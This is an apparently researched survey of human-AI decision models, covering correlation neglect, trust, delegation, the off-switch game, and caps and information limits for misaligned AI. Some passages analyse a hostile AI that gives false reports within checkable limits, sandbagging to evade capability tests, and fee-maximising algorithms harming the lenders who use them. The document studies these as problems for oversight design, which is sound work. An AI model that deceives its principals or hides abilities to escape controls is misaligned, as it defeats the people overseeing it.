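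Counting the same evidence twice can change a decision. Suppose that acting gains 1 if the answer is "yes" and loses 9 if it is "no", so the human should act only if the probability of "yes" is above 90%. The prior is 50%, and the human and the algorithm both rely on the same piece of evidence, which is right 80% of the time. When it points to "yes", the odds of "yes" are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and the human should hold back. But a human who counts the evidence twice gets odds of 16 to 1 (4 × 4), a probability of 94%, and acts. In ten such cases, they would on average gain 1 eight times and lose 9 twice, a loss of 1 per case.

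| Reliability of the shared evidence | Human's estimate after a "yes" | Does the human act? | Average result after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | No | 0 |
| 76% | 91% | Yes | −1.4 |
| 80% | 94% | Yes | −1.0 |
| 85% | 97% | Yes | −0.5 |
| 95% | 99.7% | Yes | +0.5 |

The harm occurs only when the evidence is between 75% and 90% reliable. Below 75%, even the doubled evidence does not bring the human to the cutoff, and above 90%, acting is the right choice anyway. A better scanner that raised the reliability from 70% to 76% would therefore make decisions worse. Within the harmful range, the human and the algorithm would each have held back if deciding alone, so the losses come entirely from combining them.

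Counting the same evidence twice can do harm if the human also has other evidence. Suppose a doctor's physical examination is right 80% of the time and a scan 70%, with independent errors. When the two conflict, the doctor should follow the examination, since its likelihood ratio is 4 and the scan's is 2.3. If an AI then reports what it sees in the same scan and the doctor counts the scan twice, the doctor gives it a ratio of 5.4 and follows it instead, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. If there is no other evidence and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, double-counting does no harm, because it makes the human more confident without changing which answer they favour.

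### How much the human and the AI know in common

Real sources usually share some but not all of their evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models this with a large pool of small clues about an unknown number. The human and the AI each see some of the clues, and whoever sees more makes a more precise estimate. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The human knows how precise both estimates are but treats them as independent.

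Let T be the sum of the precisions of the prior, the human and the AI, and let τ be the AI's precision. The average squared error of a human who uses the AI is then

1/T + 2λτ/T².

The first term is the error if the sources really were independent, and the second is the extra error from their overlap. The paper compares the total error with those of the human alone and the AI alone. Assistance *augments* the human if it lowers their error and *impairs* them if it raises their error. The paper also examines when the two together do better than either alone (complementarity) and when automation is best.

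As the AI improves, a team can move through these regimes in three ways:

- If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it adds is new. The team starts with complementarity and moves to automation.
- If the overlap is somewhat above one half, a weak AI impairs the human. A better one leads to complementarity and a better one still to automation.
- If the overlap is very high, the team is never the best choice. The human should work alone until the AI is as good as they are, and the AI should work alone after that.

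The maximum overlap that allows complementarity depends on how much the human knows, and is 75% when the human's information is as precise as the prior. The next table uses that level of human precision with an overlap of two-thirds. In this case, the AI starts to help when its precision reaches 67% of the human's, and does better alone above 111%. The errors in the table are new calculations from the paper's formulas.

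| AI's precision, relative to the human's | Human alone | Human with AI, ignoring the overlap | AI alone | Human with AI, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 | 0.491 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 140% | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 | 0.415 |

The impairment in the first row is only 2%. By the formula, double-counting can raise the human's average squared error by at most 12.5%, whatever the overlap. The harm was much greater in the scanner example because the decision depended on a single cutoff, and a moderate error in the human's probability estimate was enough to move it across that cutoff.

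The paper calls automation "inevitable" as AI improves, but this holds only if the human keeps making the same mistake. In the last row, a human who allowed for the overlap would still do slightly better than the AI alone. The prediction also assumes that the overlap stays about the same while the AI improves. That would be true if the AI picked up new clues at random from a fixed pool, since the human would already have the same share of the new clues as of the old ones. It may not be true if the AI gets new sensors, or if developers follow the paper's advice and train it to predict what humans miss.

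### Adding trust to the model

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends this framework to yes-or-no decisions and lets the human give the AI too much or too little weight. When the human ignores overlap completely, the model is Grether's rule with the correct weight on the human's own evidence and a weight of β, called trust, on the AI's.

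Too little trust can partly make up for double-counting. The AI can impair the human only if the human already has more than 1 − β/2 of the AI's evidence, which is 50% at full trust and 75% at half trust. Suppose the human is right 80% of the time and already has 90% of the AI's evidence. In the model, the AI has to be right at least 77% of the time to help a human who trusts it fully, but only 74% of the time to help one who gives it half weight. Training people to trust an AI fully therefore does not always improve their decisions. With a strong AI, however, low trust is a disadvantage. At an overlap of 50%, the AI alone does better than the human using it once the AI is right 84% of the time if the human gives it half weight, and 86% if they give it full weight.

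Double-counting lowers accuracy only slightly in this model when both mistakes are equally bad. At full trust, it reduces the 80% human's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The strength of the evidence varies from case to case, and counting some of it twice changes the answer only in close cases, where the human was likely to be wrong anyway.

Kong and colleagues then apply the model to ChatBench, an existing dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. For each question, workers gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw a response from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers.

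| | Workers with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Without an AI, workers were right 61.2% of the time, so both models helped them a lot. But GPT-4o was significantly more accurate alone than with the workers, while the difference for Llama could easily be due to chance. The workers' estimated trust was 0.285, a little over a quarter of the correct weight.

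Overlap was low, at about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. For the AI to impair workers with this little trust, overlap would have to be above 0.86. So double-counting can't have done them much harm, and the data also reject the hypothesis that they ignored overlap completely. The stronger model overlapped less with the workers than the weaker one did, which is some evidence against assuming that overlap stays fixed as AI improves.

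The trust estimate probably overstates how badly the workers judged the AI. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by having it answer each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. The workers saw one response and had no access to that record, which may explain some of what the model classifies as undertrust.

A simulation suggests the same thing. When a worker and the AI disagreed, the researchers replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. This rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who, unlike the rule, could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

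### Whether people follow a rule like this

Grether's rule may not describe how people respond to an AI whose reliability they don't know. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. An AI then gave its assessment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

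People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong belief and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Grether's rule predicts relatively small changes whenever a belief is close to 0 or 1, even if the AI contradicts it. The rule predicted new data less well than two alternatives. In one of these, people move part of the way from their own estimate to the nearest one that fits the recommendation, and don't move at all if their estimate already fits. The same patterns appeared when the researchers told participants how accurate the AI was.

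This matters for correlation neglect because the harm in the scanner example came from agreement. The human was 80% sure and became 94% sure when the algorithm agreed. In the experiment, people who were already more than about 62% sure that someone was over 21 barely changed their estimate, on average, when the AI agreed. If the human in the scanner example reacted the same way, they would stay near 80% and rightly hold back. However, a numerical forecast might be more persuasive than "More likely Over 21", and Kovach and colleagues note that a version of Grether's rule with both underweighting and neglect of overlap fit radiologists' beliefs better than several alternatives.

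### One weight for every case

A person who trusts each source the right amount on average can still go wrong by trusting it equally in every case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) calls this naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

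Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A manager knows that a festival will raise sales of the first to 140. The manager has no extra information about the second but has a hunch that it will sell 120, and it will actually sell 100. Averaging the manager's and algorithm's predictions gives 120 for the first product and 110 for the second, and both are wrong. Putting more weight on the manager's predictions would improve the first and worsen the second, so no single weight gets both right. Both would be right if the manager added 40 to the algorithm's prediction for the first product and left its prediction for the second unchanged.

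In an experiment where people predicted demand for 20 products, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that naive weighting, in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm had used reduced error by 25%, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked reduced error by 34%.

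The third approach should in principle also prevent double-counting. A doctor who starts from the AI's estimate and adjusts it only for information the AI didn't have doesn't count the shared scan twice. But the doctor needs to know what information the AI had, which is harder to determine for a large language model than for a sales forecast with a short list of inputs.

### Whether experience corrects the mistake

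People might learn how much to trust each source by using an algorithm repeatedly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

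When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

These participants trusted a bad adviser too much, while the ChatBench workers seem to have trusted a good one too little. Both errors may occur because people give every AI a moderate amount of trust, regardless of its accuracy. Kong and colleagues found that workers behaved almost identically with the stronger and the weaker AI, and Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback didn't distinguish between a perfect adviser and a useless one.

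Feedback worked quickly in these experiments because one chatbot was always right and the other always wrong. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. To be reasonably sure that an algorithm is right 85% of the time rather than 80%, a person needs to see the outcomes of about 250 cases. If the algorithm reports its confidence, the person also has to learn how often it is right at each confidence level, which *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes as a gradual process. Outcomes may also arrive late. In Allegheny, a social worker could wait two years to find out whether a low score was right.

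The human in the overlap model knows how accurate each source is and still double-counts the evidence the sources share. To correct this correlation neglect, they need to notice how often the two sources are wrong together. In the scanner example, a human who believes that the sources are right 94% of the time when they agree expects them to be wrong in about one such case in 17, but the true rate is one in five. After 20 such cases, they would have seen about four errors instead of one, which might be enough to make them suspicious.

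Most research can't show how well people learn how much to trust each source. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decisions, only six of which gave participants feedback on outcomes. The paper also reanalysed trial-level data from three studies and found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

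### What to show someone who is still learning

If people can learn, the algorithm's designer has to choose between showing them information they can use well now and information they would use well later. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that chooses which medical tests a doctor sees. The doctor then predicts the patient's risk, giving each test the weight they think it deserves.

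In one example, the correct weights on three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its correct weight to the average squared error, while including it adds the square of the doctor's error in the weight. Leaving out the first test adds 0.09, and including it adds 0.25. The first test is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so much that they do better without it. A test helps only if the doctor's weight has the right sign and is less than twice the correct weight.

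That changes if the doctor learns. Suppose they discover a test's correct weight after using it once.

| Tests shown | Error for the first patient | Error for each later patient | Total after two patients | Total after three patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |
| Second and third only | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.2725 |

Showing all three tests is better from the third patient onwards. If each use removed only a tenth of the doctor's mistake, the first test would not be worth showing unless the doctor expected to see more than about ten patients.

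Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm can always choose a fixed set of tests at the start that does as well as any plan that changes the tests over time, such as starting with easy tests and gradually adding harder ones. Postponing a difficult test doesn't make it easier to learn, so the doctor would make the same mistakes later and have less time to benefit from the lesson. The best set includes more informative tests when the doctor learns faster or the designer cares more about future patients.

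The model assumes that doctors get closer to the correct weight for a test each time they use it. The chatbot experiments suggest that this requires feedback. A doctor who never found out what happened to the patients might overreact to the first test indefinitely, in which case the designer should leave that test out permanently. The model also assumes that the doctor must make the prediction. In the example, the algorithm has all the correct weights and the doctor has no private information, so the algorithm could make the prediction itself, without error, starting with the first patient.

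## Handing the decision to the algorithm

The doctor in the last example had nothing to add, so letting the algorithm decide would have been easy. The choice is harder for someone who has information the algorithm lacks and must decide whether to let it act before seeing what it would do. Drivers face this choice when they switch on automatic driving, as do people who let an AI agent book their flights. They may not know where the algorithm is reliable, or it may optimize for a goal they don't share.

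### Why the best algorithm can be a poor partner

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person and an algorithm that have access to different features of a case. Cases that look alike to the person form a *category*. For each category, the person knows whether they or the algorithm would do better on average, and hands over the whole category if the algorithm would. The algorithm then acts on those cases without review.

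Suppose a shop manager has to order extra crates of ice cream. The manager knows whether there is a festival in town, and the ordering algorithm accurately predicts whether it will be hot. The four combinations of festival and weather are equally common, and the right orders are as follows.

| | Cool day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 1 |
| Festival day | 0 | 10 |

The loss is the square of the error. A manager working alone does best by ordering 0.5 crates on ordinary days and 5 on festival days, for an average loss of 12.6. The best stand-alone algorithm orders nothing on cool days and 5.5 crates on hot days, for an average loss of 10.1. If the manager decides on ordinary days and hands festival days over to the algorithm, the average loss falls to 5.2.

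Another algorithm orders nothing on cool days and 10 crates on hot ones. On its own it has a loss of 20.3, twice that of the first algorithm, because it orders nine crates too many on hot ordinary days. But the manager uses it only on festival days, when it is always right. The only remaining loss, which averages 0.125, comes from the manager's guesses on ordinary days.

The second algorithm works better with the manager because the manager's decision to use it conveys information. The algorithm has no data on festivals, but its designer can assume there is one whenever the algorithm runs. If a hot festival day called for 100 crates, the team's loss would be 613 with the best stand-alone algorithm but would stay at 0.125 with the festival specialist. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this gap has no upper limit. In their own main example, which has four categories on each side, designing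 the algorithm for the three categories that the person finds hard cuts the team's loss from 54.5 to 5.3.

So replacing one algorithm with a more accurate one can make decisions worse, even when the person shares the designer's goals and knows exactly when to use each algorithm. Blackwell's theorem still holds, because both algorithms have the same information and the manager never sees it. If the algorithm could show the manager the weather, every order would be right.

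A company that earns more when people use its algorithm more may not want to build the one that helps them most. Suppose a hot festival day calls for 5 crates. An algorithm that orders 1.6 crates on every hot day is slightly better than the manager on both kinds of day, so the manager always uses it, and the average loss is 2.98. The manager would use a festival specialist half as often, but the average loss would be 0.125.

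### Finding the best partner

To build the best partner, the designer has to choose which of the person's categories the algorithm should serve and optimise it for those alone. The number of possible choices grows from four with two categories to more than a million with 20. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

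Some versions of the problem are much easier. In one, the right action is the sum of two parts, one that depends on what the person sees and one that depends on what the algorithm sees, and the two kinds of information are independent. The designer can then rank the categories by the person's part and consider only unbroken stretches of the ranking. The ice cream example isn't of this type, because a festival matters only on hot days. The problem is also manageable if either the person or the algorithm sees only a few features that the other doesn't. Checking whether some design would eliminate the loss completely is always easy.

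A designer could instead release a general-purpose algorithm, see where people use it, retrain it on those cases, and repeat. This works right away in the ice cream example, since the manager uses the first algorithm only on festival days. But the process can get stuck on a worse design. In one example from the paper, it settles on a design that serves two of the person's four categories, while the best design serves only one of the other two and takes nearly the opposite actions. However, in simulations where the right action was a weighted sum of independent features, the results came close to the best possible as the number of features grew.

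### No rule for combining forecasts is always safe

The manager knew how well the algorithm performed in each category, but an organisation often knows only that the person and the algorithm each make calibrated forecasts. It wants a fixed rule for combining the two forecasts into a decision, such as averaging them or following the more confident forecast.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider rules that assign a "yes" or "no" to every combination of forecasts from two or more calibrated forecasters. They call a rule *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is right at least as often as the least accurate forecaster. They prove that every reliable rule is *non-collaborative*, meaning that it always follows the same forecaster, whatever the others predict, as long as nobody's forecast is exactly 0 or 1. (If that forecaster says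 exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same answer.) Any other rule is, in some setting, right less often than the least accurate forecaster.

Two invented hospitals show why. In both, a doctor and an algorithm each forecast either 90% or 20% for every patient.

| Doctor's forecast | Algorithm's forecast | Patients | Ill at hospital A | Ill at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 | 40 |
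| 90% | 20% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% | 90% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% | 20% | 45 | 10 | 5 |

All the forecasts are calibrated. At either hospital, the doctor gives 50 patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 45 of them are. The doctor gives another 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of them are ill. The same numbers hold for the algorithm. The doctor and the algorithm are each right 85% of the time.

When the doctor and the algorithm disagree, one forecasts a 90% chance of illness and the other 20%. The 90% forecast is the more confident, so following the more confident forecast means answering "ill". Averaging the two gives 55%, which also means "ill". Either rule is right 90% of the time at hospital B but only 80% at hospital A, where it does worse than both the doctor and the algorithm. Answering "not ill" in every disagreement would be right 90% of the time at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. The forecasts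 can't be used to tell the hospitals apart, because each combination of forecasts occurs equally often at both.

The theorem also rules out majority voting among three or more forecasters. Its one exception is a forecaster who is completely certain. A calibrated forecast of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, so a hospital could safely let one party decide by default and let the other overrule it only when certain. A forecast of 95% isn't enough, because it may be much less reliable in the cases where the other party disagrees.

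Peng and colleagues point out that successful ways of combining forecasts rely on more than calibration. They also need either independent errors, as in the benchmark at the start of this report, or knowledge from past cases of how the forecasts and outcomes are related. At either hospital, a record of what happened when the doctor and the algorithm disagreed would be enough to raise accuracy to 90%. The theorem shows that an organisation without such a record can't rule out being like hospital A, but it doesn't show how common such places are.

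### When the algorithm has a different goal

Giving an algorithm more information can harm the decision-maker if the algorithm's goal differs from theirs. Suppose a bank can make 20 loans and has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would pay on time and 20 would pay late. The bank gains 1 from each loan repaid on time and loses 3 on each late one. It buys an algorithm from a company that designed it to maximise late fees. If the algorithm can't tell the applicants apart, it picks 16 good borrowers and 4 bad ones on average, and the bank gains 4. If it can identify the late payers perfectly, it lends to all 20 of them and the bank loses 60. An algorithm with the bank's goal would use the same information to pick 20 good borrowers, and the bank would gain 20.

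A principal can have good reason to hand decisions to an algorithm that doesn't share her goals exactly. People use financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than the fees. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, distinguish between handing over every possible decision and handing over a particular kind. A principal would be willing to hand over every decision only if she would agree with the agent's ranking of any two actions once she learned its beliefs and values, which requires nearly perfect alignment. For a particular kind of decision, greater accuracy can make up for a considerable difference in goals. The agent's abilities can also change which decisions come up, since an AI with more options may get into situations the principal would never have faced.

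If a principal doesn't know an algorithm's goals, she can limit the damage by restricting what it sees or what it can do.

### Limiting what the algorithm sees

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, model a decision-maker who wants advice from an AI that is either fully aligned with her or fully hostile. Suppose a hospital is considering a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows that 30% of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. It gives the AI one new fact about each patient, such as whether they have a certain heartbeat pattern, and the AI reports how the need for treatment varies with that fact. The hospital then treats any group in which the AI reports that at least half the patients need it. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a hostile one lies, but its report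 must still match the known overall rate of 30%.

If the new fact singles out 10% of patients, the best case is that they all need treatment and the AI says so, for a gain of 0.1 per patient in the population. The worst case is that none of them do and the AI says they all do, for a loss of 0.1. The AI can't trick the hospital into treating the other 90%, because at least half of them, or 45% of all patients, would have to need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 30% of all patients do. Singling out more patients, up to 30%, raises the possible gain and the possible loss equally. If the principal weights the two cases by the probability that the AI is aligned or hostile, she should single out 30% when the AI is more likely aligned than hostile, and otherwise tell it nothing.

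The tradeoff is worse when the hospital knows less to begin with. If 40% of patients need treatment, a fact that singles out exactly those patients gives a hostile AI another way to lie. It can report that nobody in that group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the other 60% do. This matches the known 40% total, and the hospital treats the 60% who don't need it.

| Share of patients the new fact singles out | Best case | Worst case |
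|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 |

Below 20%, the remaining group is too large for the second lie to work. Going from 20% to 40% adds 0.2 to the best case and subtracts 0.4 from the worst, so the increase is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is hostile is below one-third. If that chance is between one-third and one-half, the hospital should stop just short of 20%.

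The hospital can do better if it knows roughly how informative a fact could be. Suppose again that 30% of patients need treatment, and that the AI is equally likely to be aligned or hostile. Without that knowledge, the expected gain from using the AI is zero. The best choice under Fudenberg and Liang's formula is a fact that singles out about 16% of patients and could prove that a patient needs treatment, but could never lower the probability below about 16%. The gain is then 0.16 at best, and the loss is only 0.11 at worst, because some of the wrongly chosen patients need the treatment anyway.

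These figures compare extremes. The best case assumes the new fact is as useful as possible, and the worst case assumes it is as open to abuse as possible. An AI with partly different goals, like the bank's, falls somewhere in between. The paper leaves partial alignment to future work.

### Limiting what the algorithm can do

The other option is to cap the AI's choice, as in Holmström's model. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply that model to a principal who doesn't know the AI's bias, meaning how far it overshoots the right number. They find that the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided no possible bias exceeds the cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.55, the best cap is 0.573.

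Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap does at least as well as any menu of options. The principal can't improve on it by asking the AI about its bias and giving a looser cap to one that reports a small bias, because every AI would report a small bias.

Whether testing the AI's capabilities first helps depends on how capability relates to bias. This assumes that an AI can hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable AIs are less biased, the principal can reward high scores with looser caps, so no AI has a reason to hide an ability. If more capable AIs are more biased, she would like to give high scorers tighter caps, but they would then do badly on purpose, so the test is useless to her.

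The paper's most surprising result is that a more "interpretable" AI can be worse for the principal. It defines interpretability as how narrow the range of possible biases is. Compare an AI whose bias is certain to be 0.4 with one whose bias is 0.25 or 0.55, which also averages 0.4. (The losses below are new calculations from the model.)

| Bias | Best cap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
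| 0.25 or 0.55, and the principal can't tell which | 0.573 | 0.070 |
| 0.25 or 0.55, and the principal finds out before setting the cap | 0.75 or 0.50 | 0.063 |

The less predictable AI is better for her because the cap limits the harm when its bias is large, and the AI uses its freedom well when its bias is small. For symmetric distributions of bias, the less predictable AI is better when the cap is below twice the average bias. When the average bias is small, the more predictable AI is better.

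The last row shows that the principal never loses, and may gain, by learning the bias of the AI she actually has in time to adjust the cap. The first two rows instead compare AIs from two training methods, one with more predictable results than the other, so they aren't an argument against examining an AI.

### Whether an algorithm should wait for approval

A principal can also let the algorithm propose an action and have a person approve it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an algorithm that could act immediately should wait for approval. The algorithm can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. The algorithm is trying to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

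If the person always knows whether the action is good for them and never makes a mistake, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person lets good actions through and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the algorithm assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

People do make mistakes, however. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average. If the person wrongly stops a good action or wrongly allows a bad one with probability e, waiting is worth

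0.9(1 − e) − 0.2e = 0.9 − 1.1e.

Waiting is worth more than 0.7 only if e is below about 18%. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting at once is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.01e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 2%.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for someone who is wrong 5% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
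|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 2% |

A person who is wrong 5% of the time is a useful check on the first algorithm but makes the second algorithm's results worse. Even with that person in place, the second algorithm leads to better results than the first, so upgrading still helps. Most of the harm comes from the person blocking good actions, because good actions far outnumber bad ones. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

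A single error rate is a simplification, because people in the paper's model make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. This makes waiting more attractive when a bad action would be disastrous. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and shows that the best choice depends on only five statistics.

The algorithm must also accurately estimate the probability that its action is good. If it puts that probability at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.90, it won't wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time. Acting immediately yields 0.70 on average, while waiting would yield 0.79. Making the algorithm underconfident isn't a good solution, because it then asks the person too often or proposes the wrong action.

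This reasoning assumes that the algorithm aims to serve the person's interests and treats a refusal as evidence about those interests. Waiting for approval would not help the bank's algorithm maximise late fees, because a refusal would only reduce them. The calculation shows when an algorithm that serves the person should wait, but gives no reason to expect an algorithm with another goal to do so.

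### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The person in the off-switch game knows everything relevant to the choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that always waiting for the person's decision can then be a mistake, even if the person is perfectly rational and shares the algorithm's goals. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer has the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code is for. The four combinations are equally likely.

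| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, a user with the old system should say no, since running it is worth −1 on average, and a user with the new system should say yes. The average result is then 1. If the AI instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. Old-version code is fairly safe on either system, so the AI can run it without information about the user's system.

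If the AI or the person knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone with no loss. When each knows something the other doesn't, more information never reduces what the two can achieve together, but it can change how often the AI should ask the person. Garber and colleagues find that giving the person more information can even make it best for the AI to ask less often.

A request for approval can also fail because the person doesn't understand what it means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of damage. She therefore expects the grab to be worth 49 on average, so if the robot merely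 asks for permission, she says yes. She would refuse only if she put the chance of damage above 34%.

The problem disappears if the robot and the operator both act on the rule that the robot asks only when something is wrong. The operator can then infer from the request that the shelf is damaged, and she stops the grab. If the robot asked before every grab, she would learn nothing about the shelf from its requests, and she would approve this one too.

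## Measuring which cases to automate

A principal can use the models so far to decide which cases to automate if she knows the human's cutoff, private information, effort and biases. She rarely knows all of these, but she may not need to. She can instead measure how often the human is right at each level of the algorithm's forecast and compare that with how often the algorithm would be right alone.

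### Triage and learning to defer

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) proposed *algorithmic triage*, which means estimating the human's and the algorithm's error on each case and automating the cases where the algorithm's advantage is largest. Most discussions of automation, they noted, instead compare average errors and treat the choice as automating everything or nothing. They tested triage on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm 4%, but dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, but its error rate on a small group of others was far above its average. Automating the easy photographs also let more doctors look at each of the hard ones.

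A related method, *learning to defer*, trains the algorithm to choose which cases to pass to an expert. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), one component predicts the answer and another, the "rejector", decides whether to defer. Both learn from samples of the expert's past decisions.

Such work usually assumes that the expert's answer depends only on the case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for example, defines the expert as "a fixed predictor". This assumption makes it easy to evaluate a policy without running it, by combining the algorithm's answers on some cases with people's recorded answers on the rest. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did this for a policy that accepted the AI's answer or kept the participant's, depending on the gap between the AI's two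 highest predicted probabilities. The policy had the highest accuracy in the comparison, but the paper treats the result only as a reference point because no new participants had worked under the policy.

People may answer differently when they know that an algorithm has passed them a case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who read the records of hospital patients with breathing failure and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of three conditions, and an AI gave a score for each. For one group of clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong scores, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". In those decisions, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they had no AI. The rate of unneeded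 treatment hardly changed. The clinicians had all confirmed that a missing score didn't mean the patient was free of the condition, but some may still have read it that way.

### One curve for everything about the human

Agarwal and colleagues' method allows for such reactions. It uses a single function, V(x), the probability that a human classifies a case correctly after learning that the algorithm's calibrated forecast is x. If the principal automates the case instead, she is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. She should therefore automate the cases where V(x) is below this probability and delegate the rest to humans.

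V(x) reflects the human's private information, effort and biases, so the principal doesn't have to estimate them separately. If an organisation already shows its staff the algorithm's forecasts and later learns the right answers, it can estimate V from its own records.

As in the benchmark, a rational human who cares only about accuracy would never do worse than automation. Where V falls below the automation line, the human is misjudging the evidence or cares about something other than accuracy. The curve alone doesn't show which, but the principal should automate those cases either way.

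### When to hide part of the forecast

The principal must also decide what to tell the human in the cases she delegates. Hiding information always merges cases with different forecasts into one group, and the human learns only the group's average forecast. If accuracy in that group equals the value of V at the average forecast, the principal can use the V curve to work out whether merging helps.

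Suppose that 42% of a batch of cases have a forecast of 24% and the rest have a forecast of 81%, so the average is 57%. In the experiment described below, people were correct about 73% of the time at a forecast of 24%, 79% at 81%, and 64% at 57%. They would therefore be correct about 76% of the time if shown each case's forecast, and about 64% if told only the average.

Merging never helps if V is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. The principal should then show the full forecast in every case she delegates. If V is not convex, hiding part of the forecast may be better. Merging extreme forecasts can help when people underreact most to those, and merging moderate ones can help when a somewhat confident forecast makes people stop making an effort.

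Xu's reluctant human has a non-convex curve, so the principal does better by hiding the predictions of an algorithm that is right 70% of the time. The method applies the reasoning of Bayesian persuasion to a measured curve instead of a theoretical one.

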